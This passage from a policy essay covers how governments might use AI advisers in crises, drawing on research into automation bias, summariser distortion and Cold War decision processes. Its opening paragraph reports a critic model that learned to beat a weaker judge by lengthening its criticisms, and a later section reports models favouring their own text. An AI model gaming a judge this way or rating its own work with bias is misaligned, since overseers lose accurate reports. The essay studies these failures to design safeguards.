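However, an opponent alone may not be enough. When researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to criticise mathematical solutions before a weaker judge, its criticisms grew longer and it soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length. Training with a limited critic then kept the judge more accurate than training without one, but they admit that the limits also prevented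 the critic from explaining subtle points.

A false argument can win even a fair debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. A long chain of inferences about an admiral's loyalties and career could easily contain such a flaw.

So the better argument has a good chance when both sides have similar resources and the judge can check what they say. George had already asked for comparable resources among human advocates, and AI makes that condition easier to break. If the defence ministry brings forty claims written by a model and the foreign ministry brings the five its desk officer had time to write, the foreign minister will struggle to answer them all. The custodian-manager could give both ministries the same model and word limit, and allow each only a few factual claims, each with its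 supporting document attached. Staff should check those claims before the leader reads them and mark any they could not confirm in time.

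## Can required human dissent keep judgement independent of AI?

Checking a model's claims takes people who can tell when the model is wrong. A government could require officials to give their own assessment and record where they disagree with the AI. But an official who reads the model's answer first is no longer a separate source. If an analyst reads the model's claim that a blockading navy is probably bluffing and then writes the same, the leader can't tell whether the analyst reached that view independently or copied it from the model.

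Suppose an analyst and a model are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The analyst reads the model's forecast and moves halfway towards it. This reduces the analyst's squared error by about a third, but raises the correlation between their errors to about 0.8. The leader therefore learns much less by comparing the two forecasts, even though the analyst's has improved.

### How far do people follow the machine?

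Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of ignoring a system that deserves trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

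People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that those who know more understand its limits. Their explanation is plausible, but changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got only 53 per cent of answers right in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

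*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent, but practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

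The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

Experts also lean on AI in slower work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7 per cent of the time an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. In their final figures, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one, close to the halfway move in the example above. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.

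People do not always defer to AI, however. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed a first opinion on breast scans. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from another radiologist. Their task was to check a reading, which may have made them more critical than people who ask for advice.

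### Does answering first help?

One way to reduce automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. According to *AI Watchdog (2026)*, such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study in which three of these designs failed when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)* reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

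*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent before they saw it and 82 per cent afterwards. The difference between 85 and 82 could easily be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first may therefore not make the final decision more accurate, but it gives a government a record of what the person thought before the AI had any influence.

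The AI can also copy the human. In the group that answered first, doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of these cases, its list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses only 3 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced GPT-4, but withholding the human's answer from the model is still a more sensible precaution than telling the model to ignore it.

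### "You don't get to come into my office"

Some officials now require the use of AI. In September 2026, an unnamed US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models, told DefenseScoop about an "edict" they had given their team (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anyone who brought in a product they hadn't run through AI at least once would not "get to come into my office". The official said the rule was partly meant "to force that learning, because it's a different skill."

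This is a reasonable goal. Staff who never use a model won't discover where it fails, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with the most experience follow it less readily. The edict is one official's rule for one team, and it doesn't require staff to consult the AI first. An analyst could first write an assessment, then ask a model to criticise it and correct two errors.

But the official can't tell which analysts worked that way. Every paper that reaches the office has been through a model, and the finished text doesn't show what the analyst believed beforehand and what the model suggested. So if five analysts agree about the blockade, their agreement may come from the model. Requiring staff to attach the dated draft they wrote before running their work through AI would be a small addition to the rule and would preserve most of its benefit.

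### The Dissent Channel

A record of independent judgement is of little use if officials are afraid to sign it. The State Department's formal answer to this problem is the Dissent Channel, which it set up in 1971 during the Vietnam War. According to The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith*, a diplomat or civil servant who disagrees with a policy can send a message to the department's policy planning director. The director passes it to the secretary of state and other top officials, who must reply within 30 to 60 days. The channel carries about five to ten messages a year, and department rules forbid penalties for using it.

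The channel gets an objection past the sender's superiors, but it has rarely changed a policy quickly. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, condemned US support for Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, whose army was massacring civilians there. Richard Nixon kept supporting Yahya Khan, and Blood lost his post. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, diplomats there reportedly warned through the channel that the Afghan government could collapse, and advised an earlier withdrawal than the one the Biden administration chose.

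A House committee chairman later demanded to see the Afghanistan message and threatened to hold Secretary of State Antony Blinken in contempt, and Blinken agreed to share it with members. That helped Congress judge the withdrawal, but the State Department had long argued that staff would write less freely if outsiders could read their messages. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes the channel as a confidential way to dissent without fear of "retaliation or exposure", and a sender can't count on that if a committee can demand the text.

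In 2025 officials used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, but the administration went ahead. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), published by the diplomats' own association, credits the officials' message with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny of the decision. The association gave an award to ten officers who took part.

The State Department (2026) still has an "internal dissent channel", and its rules dated 2 January exempt messages in the channel from the usual review of what employees say about the department's work. But employees may not feel safe using it. In August 2025 the diplomats' union warned members that anything they said or wrote, even discreetly, could be used against them, according to The Independent's *US diplomats 'fear' telling the Trump administration hard truths amid firings*. A department spokesperson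 replied that the department valued candid insights.

Many of the people who might have dissented have also left. Hansler (2026), in *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out*, reports that the department finished firing nearly 250 foreign service officers in May 2026, and that the union estimates about 2,000 left in 2025. Former officials told her the cuts had removed entire offices that could have advised on the war with Iran. The department says the cuts eliminated duplication and did not harm its work. Required dissent depends on having analysts who know the subject, whether or not they have read a model's answer first.

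### A recorded disagreement about Iraq

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research had a different kind of protection in 2002, because an American intelligence agency that disagrees with a joint estimate can put its own view in the text. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons stated that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme, but the bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case for this. Most agencies believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The bureau doubted this and thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

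The bureau was right on all three points. It could disagree partly because it had its own analysts, who answered to the secretary of state, and because it listened to centrifuge experts in the Energy Department who had reached their own conclusion about the tubes. But an adviser who is independent on one question can still share everyone else's error on another. The bureau did not dissent from the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

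The dissent showed readers of the full classified text the opposing case, and later showed investigators that the agencies had disagreed. It did not change the estimate's main conclusion or stop the war. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name the agencies. Colin Powell, whose bureau had dissented, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that the tubes were evidence of a nuclear programme, though he conceded that experts disagreed.

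By law, the bureau is still part of the US intelligence community. But a disagreement is recorded only if someone is willing to sign it, and recent dismissals may discourage people from doing so. The Independent reports that in May 2025 the administration fired two senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, and accused them of leaking. The firings followed a memo that contradicted the administration's claims about the Venezuelan government's control of a criminal gang.

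### A sealed assessment

Both institutions depend on someone disagreeing. A government that uses AI could instead require an independent judgement on every important question, whether or not that judgement is a dissent. Requiring officials to object would only make them devil's advocates, and assigned dissent improves a group's thinking less than genuine dissent does.

In the blockade decision, the custodian-manager would first write a question that events can settle, such as whether the navy will fire on an escorted convoy within a week of its sailing. One or more analysts would answer it separately, before consulting any model about it. Each would give a probability, the main reasons for it and the evidence that would change their mind. The custodian-manager would then seal these answers by storing dated copies that nobody can alter.

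The models would receive the same question and documents as the analysts, but not the analysts' answers. After both had answered, the analysts would read the models' work and could revise their own. For every change, they would write down the old figure, the new one and the reason. They could not give the model's figure alone as a reason, but they could cite evidence the model had found, such as an intercept they had missed, once they had read it themselves. The leader would see the analysts' sealed answers, the models' answers and the revised ones on one page.

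Medicine already uses parts of this procedure. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, describes designs in which the pathologist reads the slide before seeing the AI's suggestions, and the system records each time the pathologist overrules it. Recording why people accepted the AI's suggestions would be at least as useful, because automation bias shows up when people change their judgements to agree with the AI.

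AI can influence analysts even when they are required to answer before seeing its advice. An analyst who works from AI summaries of the cables has already absorbed some of a model's judgement, so at least one analyst should read the important cables in the original. Staff in a hurry may also ask a chatbot for the "independent" answer and copy it out. Even in the doctors' trial, with a researcher present, 6 of the 43 people in the group that answered first did not fully follow the instructions.

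### What does it cost in a crisis?

The procedure takes time, which is short in a crisis. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints (2026)* found that people who had a language model from the start did better under time pressure but worse when they had enough time, while people who worked alone first showed the opposite pattern. So in a fast crisis, requiring analysts to seal their answers before seeing the AI's could make their own work worse. But Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure also increased the AI's influence on experts, which makes a prior human answer more valuable in the same situation.

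The analyst and the models can work at the same time, which avoids some of the delay. Comparing their separate readings can even save work where a second expert would otherwise have read everything. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found that pairing one human reader with an AI, and sending disagreements to an arbiter, greatly reduced the human workload compared with using two people. In some settings the results were comparable to those of two human readers, though disagreements about eye photographs are easier to settle than disagreements about an admiral's intentions.

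For a crisis lasting days, such as the blockade, a short version of the procedure would probably be enough. An analyst could spend fifteen minutes writing down a probability and two or three reasons while the models run, and afterwards explain any large change to that estimate. If a missile is already in the air, officials should skip the procedure and record that they did, so that nobody later mistakes the AI's answer for a confirmed one. Governments should also have analysts practise forecasting without a model in quiet periods, because analysts who never do so will not do it well in an emergency.

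### How much does the human add?

Three models whose errors correlate at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent advisers, by the formula for the effective number. Now add a human who is as accurate as each model and whose errors correlate with theirs at only 0.3. Set one model's average squared error at 1. The average of the three models then has a squared error of

m = [1 + 2 × 0.77] ÷ 3 ≈ 0.85

If the human's forecast gets weight w and the models' average gets the rest, the squared error of the combination is

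w²h + (1 − w)²m + 2w(1 − w)c

where h is the human's squared error, here 1, and c is the covariance between the human's errors and the models', here 0.3. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (m − c) ÷ (h + m − 2c) ≈ 0.44

which gives a squared error of about 0.61. One divided by 0.61 is about 1.6, so the group is now worth 1.6 independent advisers, each as accurate as one of the models. Adding a fourth model like the other three would have left the figure at about 1.2.

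The gain shrinks if the human is less accurate. The table keeps the correlation at 0.3.

| Human's squared error, compared with one model's | Best weight for the human | Effective number at that weight | Effective number if all four count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 44% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Twice | 21% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Four times | 7% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A human who is moderately less accurate than the AI is still worth consulting. But a human with four times the AI's squared error adds almost nothing even when the two judgements are weighted optimally, and makes the result worse when they are weighted equally. This matters because models may be better than people at some questions. In the doctors' trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it.

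The calculation assumes that nobody's errors lean consistently in one direction and that staff know the right weights, which they could learn only from a long record of sealed answers. The correlation of 0.3 is also a guess. *Learning from an Unknown DGP (2026)* describes human and AI judgements in its experiment as related but "not highly correlated". However, that description comes from a different task and concerns their judgements, not their errors.

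The human's correlation with the models may well be higher than 0.3, because the luck that helps raise the models' correlation with each other to 0.77 would also affect a human forecasting the same events. If luck accounts for about half of the models' squared error, roughly the most that is consistent with Spiro's data, the human's correlation with them would probably be at least 0.5. The group would then be worth about 1.4 advisers, still a larger gain than another model would bring.

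Letting the human see the models' answer first does less damage to the average than one might expect. If the human moves halfway towards the models before answering, and the leader then gives the human and the models equal weight, the effective number falls only from 1.6 to 1.5. It falls to 1.2 if the human copies the models. But even a halfway move makes the disagreement harder for the leader to see. Suppose the models put the chance that the navy will fire at 20 per cent, and the naval attaché would have said 70 but writes 45 after reading their answer. A leader who saw 20 and 70 would probably want to know what the attaché had noticed, but might take 20 and 45 for an ordinary difference of opinion.

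## Can an AI summariser act as the neutral manager of competing analyses?

The attaché's 70 per cent is useful only if it reaches the leader. If five analyses are condensed into one page, whoever writes that page decides which disagreements the leader sees. A government could consult three companies' models, seal its analysts' forecasts and protect its dissenters, and still lose the benefit if one summariser writes the page. The summariser may matter more than any of the advisers, because an adviser who misjudges the blockading navy adds one bad opinion to several, while a summariser that drops caveats can drop them from every opinion.

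In George's design, the custodian-manager guards against this. An AI summariser has no department to defend and can read all five papers in full, so it seems suited to the job. But the job involves more than reading, and in tests, summarisers change the content of what they read.

### Which tasks need standing?

A model can do the parts of the job that consist of careful reading. It can list untested assumptions, point out that none of the five papers mentions asking a neutral state to inspect the cargoes, and identify that three of them cite the same intercept.

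CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* similarly proposes that a model use new intelligence and the records of earlier debates between agencies to summarise those debates and draft questions for the White House staff to put to each department. This would help a new staff learn quickly what its predecessors had argued about. But the records are themselves summaries, and if the people who wrote them played down a disagreement, the model may have no way to recover it.

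Other tasks need standing in the organisation. A model can write a better sanctions paper for the treasury, but it can't assign more analysts to the subject, make the defence ministry hand over its shipping data, or defend the paper when the principals attack it. It can recommend waiting until a reconnaissance flight returns, but only an official whom the leader trusts can persuade the leader to postpone the decision. Destler doubted that even a human custodian-manager would have enough leverage for such tasks, and a model has only the leverage that people give it.

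A model's neutrality also depends on its instructions. "Summarise the main points of agreement" and "list every point on which the papers differ" would produce very different summaries of the same five papers. Brzezinski's colleagues could see that he had become an advocate, but an official who tilts a summary through its instructions may go unnoticed. Every ministry whose paper is summarised should therefore be able to read the instructions.

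### How summaries change what they summarise

#### "Probably" becomes "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve an author's degree of certainty. They had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. That judge matched the consensus of human readers better than the average reader did, although the readers often disagreed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the certainty of 46 to 70 per cent of scientific findings when rewriting them as news, and of 19 to 27 per cent of radiology findings when only paraphrasing them. Journalists changed the certainty of 24 per cent of the scientific findings in their own versions, though they had not been asked to preserve meaning.

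Most models made claims sound more certain more often than they made them sound less certain. GPT-5.4 did the opposite on the news task, weakening about twice as many findings as it strengthened. That would also mislead a leader, because it could make a well-supported warning sound like a guess.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of radiology findings sound more certain than the original when it paraphrased them once, and 40 per cent after it had paraphrased its own output five times. The scientific findings, by contrast, changed mostly in the first rewrite. In the blockade decision, a model could rewrite an analyst's "probably" at every stage between the first assessment and the leader's memorandum.

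A model has more to leave out when it works on whole documents. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models revised or summarised clinical text. With plain instructions, they kept only 33 to 55 per cent of the diagnostic findings under study. They also rewrote as definite about two in five of the uncertain findings they kept.

#### Conclusions become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research. They looked for three changes: findings about particular people turned into claims about a whole category, past results put into the present tense, and descriptions turned into recommendations. In the blockade papers, "the captains did not fire on escorted ships in two earlier disputes" might become "the navy does not fire on escorted ships". An analyst's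 finding that sanctions had hurt the adversary's shipyards might become a recommendation for sanctions.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. A change of tense alone counted as overgeneralising, so some of these errors would not have misled anyone. Developers have since replaced the models, and the Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the original texts. But a later Claude model changed the certainty of more than half the findings in Belem's news task, so a ministry shouldn't assume that one company's models are safe for every kind of summary.

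The obvious fixes gave inconsistent results. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. When Belem and colleagues combined an instruction to preserve certainty with two more general ones, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64 to 42 per cent, and the remaining errors no longer leaned strongly towards overstatement. Removing the randomness from a model's output reduced overgeneralisation in the first study but increased certainty distortion in the second. A ministry would therefore have to test its own summariser on its own papers.

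#### Minority views fade

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise public comments. It collected 1,000 comments on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead identified minority views by how unusual the text was, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.002 or less for randomly chosen comments.

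These gaps are small, and a leader's summariser would cover five papers instead of a thousand comments, so it should be less likely to overlook a lone dissenter. It could still include the dissent but soften it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, describe how summaries can imply a consensus that their sources lack. They used film reviews, in which critics often disagree about the plot or the acting. GPT-5 handled the disagreements reasonably well when it read the reviews and wrote the summary in one step, but smaller models and those with different training often did not. Results were more consistent when a program first recorded what each critic thought of each aspect of the film and combined those opinions by a fixed rule, so that the model only had to write the summary.

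Staff could adopt the first part of this method by having the summariser fill in a table of each agency's judgement, reasons and sources before it writes a summary. They should leave out the second part, a rule that picks the compromise that differs least from all the critics taken together. That may suit film reviews, but it would remove the disagreement that a leader needs to see.

#### Order and authorship

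The order of the papers may affect the summary. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion in all six possible orders. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. But measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order. Running the summariser again with the papers in reverse order is an easy way to check.

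Whether a person or a model wrote each analysis may matter more. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five older models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. The models did not detectably favour their own text over other models' text (estimated difference 1.9 percentage points, 95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6).

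Choosing a product description is very different from summarising intelligence. But if the preference for AI-written text carries over, a ministry that drafts with AI would have an advantage over one whose expert writes her own rough paper, whichever company's model writes the summary.

Models can also be biased when they judge their own work or anything linked to their own company. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other evaluators did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly linked positive words with their own names and companies, and that the bias also appeared when they evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. When several models have written analyses,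 staff should therefore remove the models' names before the summariser reads the analyses, and restore the names on the leader's page.

### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence that a model can mediate fairly between people who disagree comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tested the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind. Small groups of British participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes to select the leading statements. Participants ranked those statements and criticised the winner in private, and the system used their criticisms to write a new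 set.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues appointed one member of each of 75 groups as mediator, gave them some training and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, participants ranked revisions based on the criticisms higher than revisions by a machine that had not seen them, so they weren't just rewarding a second attempt.

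A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly by group size, and that its revisions gave the minority more than proportional weight. The machine also worked in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. These are good results for a system built on a language model that was already dated in 2024.

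But the machine was trained to find a statement that the group would endorse, not to show a leader where advisers disagree. Finding terms everyone can accept helps people who have to live under the same voting law, whereas agencies are trying to judge correctly what an enemy will do, and a judgement they all accept can still be wrong. They could probably all endorse a statement as uninformative as "the situation is serious and requires close monitoring".

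Participants' opinions also moved closer together after the machine's mediation, as its designers hoped. Among intelligence analysts, this convergence could make their errors more correlated before the leader has heard their views.

A government could keep much of the method but aim for accurate representation rather than agreement. The machine asks participants how far they agree with a group statement. A summariser for a leader could ask each author whether the summary states that author's view correctly, and revise it until they all say yes. Authors who disagree completely about the enemy could still approve the same summary.

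### Three agencies against one

Suppose that in the second week of the blockade, the adversary moves missile batteries and a field hospital to the coast beside the shipping lane. Defence intelligence, the foreign ministry and the signals agency all judge the move defensive, and each puts the chance of an attack on the convoy within a week at 10 per cent. Naval intelligence thinks the adversary is preparing to attack and puts the chance at 70 per cent. A summariser that averages their views might write:

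> Agencies assess that the deployment is probably defensive, although some risk of attack remains. The combined estimate is 25 per cent. They recommend continued monitoring.

The arithmetic is correct, since three 10s and a 70 average 25. But no agency believes that the chance is 25 per cent, and the leader can't tell that one of them is alarmed. A summary that keeps the dissent might read:

> Three agencies judge the deployment defensive and put the chance of an attack on the convoy this week at 10 per cent. The batteries moved the day after we announced the escort, and the adversary made a similar move during an exercise two years ago. All three rely on the same satellite images. Naval intelligence disagrees and puts the chance at 70 per cent. It writes: "They brought no field hospital to the exercise, but on Tuesday the units in this deployment requested blood." Only one source reported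 that request, and the other agencies consider the source unproven. Stored blood spoils within weeks, so a large delivery would be hard to explain as a precaution. The convoy sails in two days, and a flight tonight could show whether refrigerated trucks have arrived.

The second version takes perhaps half a minute longer to read. It shows the weakness in each case, so the leader is less likely to treat the split as a three-to-one vote, or to follow naval intelligence just because its warning is more vivid. The leader can also see from it what to find out next.

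That last part can matter more than the estimate. Suppose all four agencies agree that the chance of an attack is 70 per cent if the trucks are there and 10 per cent if they aren't, and the chance that they are there is one in four. The overall chance of an attack is then

0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 10 = 25 per cent

The averaged figure might be right, but a leader who has only that figure must decide whether to sail at a 25 per cent risk. With the longer summary, the leader can order the flight and decide tomorrow, when the risk will be close to either 10 or 70 per cent. If sailing is acceptable at 10 per cent and reckless at 70, the flight would help the leader decide far more than another meeting would.

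Some disagreements need less space than this. If naval intelligence had said 15 per cent, or had disputed only the number of batteries, one sentence would have been enough. One workable rule is to give a dissent its own paragraph when the leader might decide differently if it were correct. A model can suggest which dissents qualify, but a human custodian-manager should make the choice and be accountable for it.

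### Which safeguards help?

Quoting dissents word for word is the simplest safeguard and probably the most reliable. Naval intelligence would write its own objection, in at most sixty words or so, and an ordinary program would copy it onto the page so that no model could soften it. The program should copy probabilities in the same way. The surrounding summary can still undermine the quotation, for instance by placing it under a heading like "Broad agreement", and copying a dissent does nothing to fix bad writing in it.

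If each analyst had to approve the summary of their own view, they would catch many of the errors that Belem and Peters measured, because an analyst is likely to notice when "probably" has disappeared. This need not take long if the analysts all read their paragraphs at the same time. The Habermas Machine's results with criticism suggest that corrections would improve the page, but might also give those who object more than a proportional share of it. Analysts should therefore correct only their own paragraphs, and only to match the papers they submitted. Only the custodian-manager would then be left to check the heading, the order and the balance of the whole page.

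Using two summarisers from different developers is a limited safeguard, because both might drop the same caveat from the same expert's paper. Most models in Belem's tests tended to overstate certainty, and the models that Żatuchin studied shared a preference for text written by models. But error rates varied considerably between models, and staff can use differences between two summaries to find the passages to check in the originals. They should also check the originals when the summaries agree. They should not ask a third model to merge the summaries, because they would then be relying on a single summariser again.

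Spot checks against the originals are better for measuring a summariser's accuracy than for protecting a particular decision. Belem and colleagues found that smaller models changed the certainty of about a fifth of claims in academic abstracts. If a day's summaries contain 50 claims and ten are distorted, staff who check ten at random will catch at least one distortion about 92 per cent of the time. If the only distorted claim is the naval dissent, they will miss it four times out of five. Staff should therefore check every dissent and every probability, and use random checks for the rest. They should start from the original papers and look for omissions, because someone who starts from the summary will not find a dissent it left out.

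## Do cheap AI-written options help leaders or swamp them?

AI can also add to the papers that somebody has to summarise. Until recently, a government could make a proper case for only as many options as its staff had time to develop. In the blockade decision, three officials might need two days to describe one option, estimate its cost, predict how the adversary would respond and answer the obvious objections. A model can draft all of that in minutes, and it can write thirty such papers almost as easily as three.

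AI could help the leader by producing options that nobody previously had time to write. A treasury with two people working on sanctions could submit a paper as thorough as the defence ministry's, which would bring George's condition of comparable resources a little closer to being met. But the leader still has the same hour to read. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. If thirty papers arrive instead of three, either the leader gives each one a tenth of the time, or someone else chooses which ones the leader sees.

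### A menu of options for the White House

Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias make the optimistic case in a CSIS proposal for AI in the National Security Council, written around the time of the transition to Donald Trump's second term. Their model, adapted to the records of earlier administrations, would summarise old debates and help produce "a menu of policy options", such as new ways to strengthen Kyiv's position in negotiations over the war in Ukraine.

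Departments would also supply data on their current programmes, and staff would test the strategy against AI-generated scenarios. A model with the navy's maintenance records, for example, could drop an escort plan that relies on ships in dry dock, so the leader would not spend time on it. Jensen and Macias also say the model would not replace experts.

However, the proposal doesn't specify how many options the menu should contain or who would shorten it. A model adapted to earlier administrations' decisions may also keep suggesting what those administrations would have done. The proposal reports no trial, but Richard Nixon's White House is a rough precedent. It ordered far more policy analysis than its predecessors had, though officials wrote it.

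### Eighty-five studies in a year

On 21 January 1969, Nixon's first full day in office, the White House issued seven National Security Study Memoranda, which each told departments to study a question and report back. A list from the Federation of American Scientists shows 55 of these orders by 30 April and 85 by the end of the year. Seven of the first 55 concerned the Vietnam War.

The Nixon Library's *National Security Memoranda* explains that each order usually listed specific questions or asked for opinions on possible solutions. It often set a deadline, assigned the drafting to a group of departments and named the committee that would review the result. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, usually signed it. According to the Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon's Transformation of the National Security Council*, the adviser chaired the council's six key committees. Kissinger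 therefore influenced both the questions and what happened to the answers, even though the departments wrote the papers.

Nixon defended the system in a statement reproduced in the University of Groningen's *The Structure*. He said it drew on expertise from across the government and that the council's discussions helped him by "focusing the range of realistic choice". According to the State Department's official history, the system was also meant to concentrate decisions in the president's hands, because Nixon and his advisers thought Lyndon Johnson's process had been chaotic and too informal.

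Critics thought the studies served mainly to keep the departments busy. The Harvard Crimson's *The Compleat Henry Kissinger*, a hostile account from 1971, argues that Nixon and Kissinger took the crucial steps before the departments finished writing. "They had us tied up here for months and months," one State Department official said. The article also claims that Kissinger removed immediate withdrawal from the Vietnam options before the paper reached the council, which left his own plan as the most moderate on the list. An earlier article in the same student newspaper, *Kissinger in the White House*, cites close associates who said he expected nothing imaginative from the bureaucracy and wanted his own sources.

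But at least some of the studies were useful. *National Security Council Memoranda* reports that studies on arms control led to American negotiating positions in the SALT talks. Number 59, from May 1969, covered chemical and biological warfare, a subject on which George thought central control had worked well. Whatever Kissinger intended, a flood of papers gives power to the person who decides which ones matter. That person may also know things the writers don't. Nixon and Kissinger never included positions from their secret negotiations in the formal process, so a department could write an excellent paper on a question the White House was already settling in secret talks. The University of Maryland's *The Nixon Administration* says Kissinger dominated policy more than any national security adviser before or since, though it also connects his methods with the opening to China and the arms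 agreements.

The best evidence that there was too much paper comes from Kissinger's own staff. "The system is suffering an overload," Kennedy and Watts wrote in *Memorandum From Richard T. Kennedy of the National Security Council Staff*, probably in 1970. They thought many papers did not need a full council meeting, and proposed sending more of them straight from the review committee to Nixon. This would have saved the principals' time, but fewer papers would have been debated in front of the president. They also wanted a written case for each new study. The list shows only 26 new studies in 1970, although the pace had already slowed by mid-1969.

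Kissinger needed hundreds of officials to produce all this paper, and they could add what they knew and complain to reporters. An adviser with AI models could produce as much without consulting any officials.

### How many ideas are in thirty answers?

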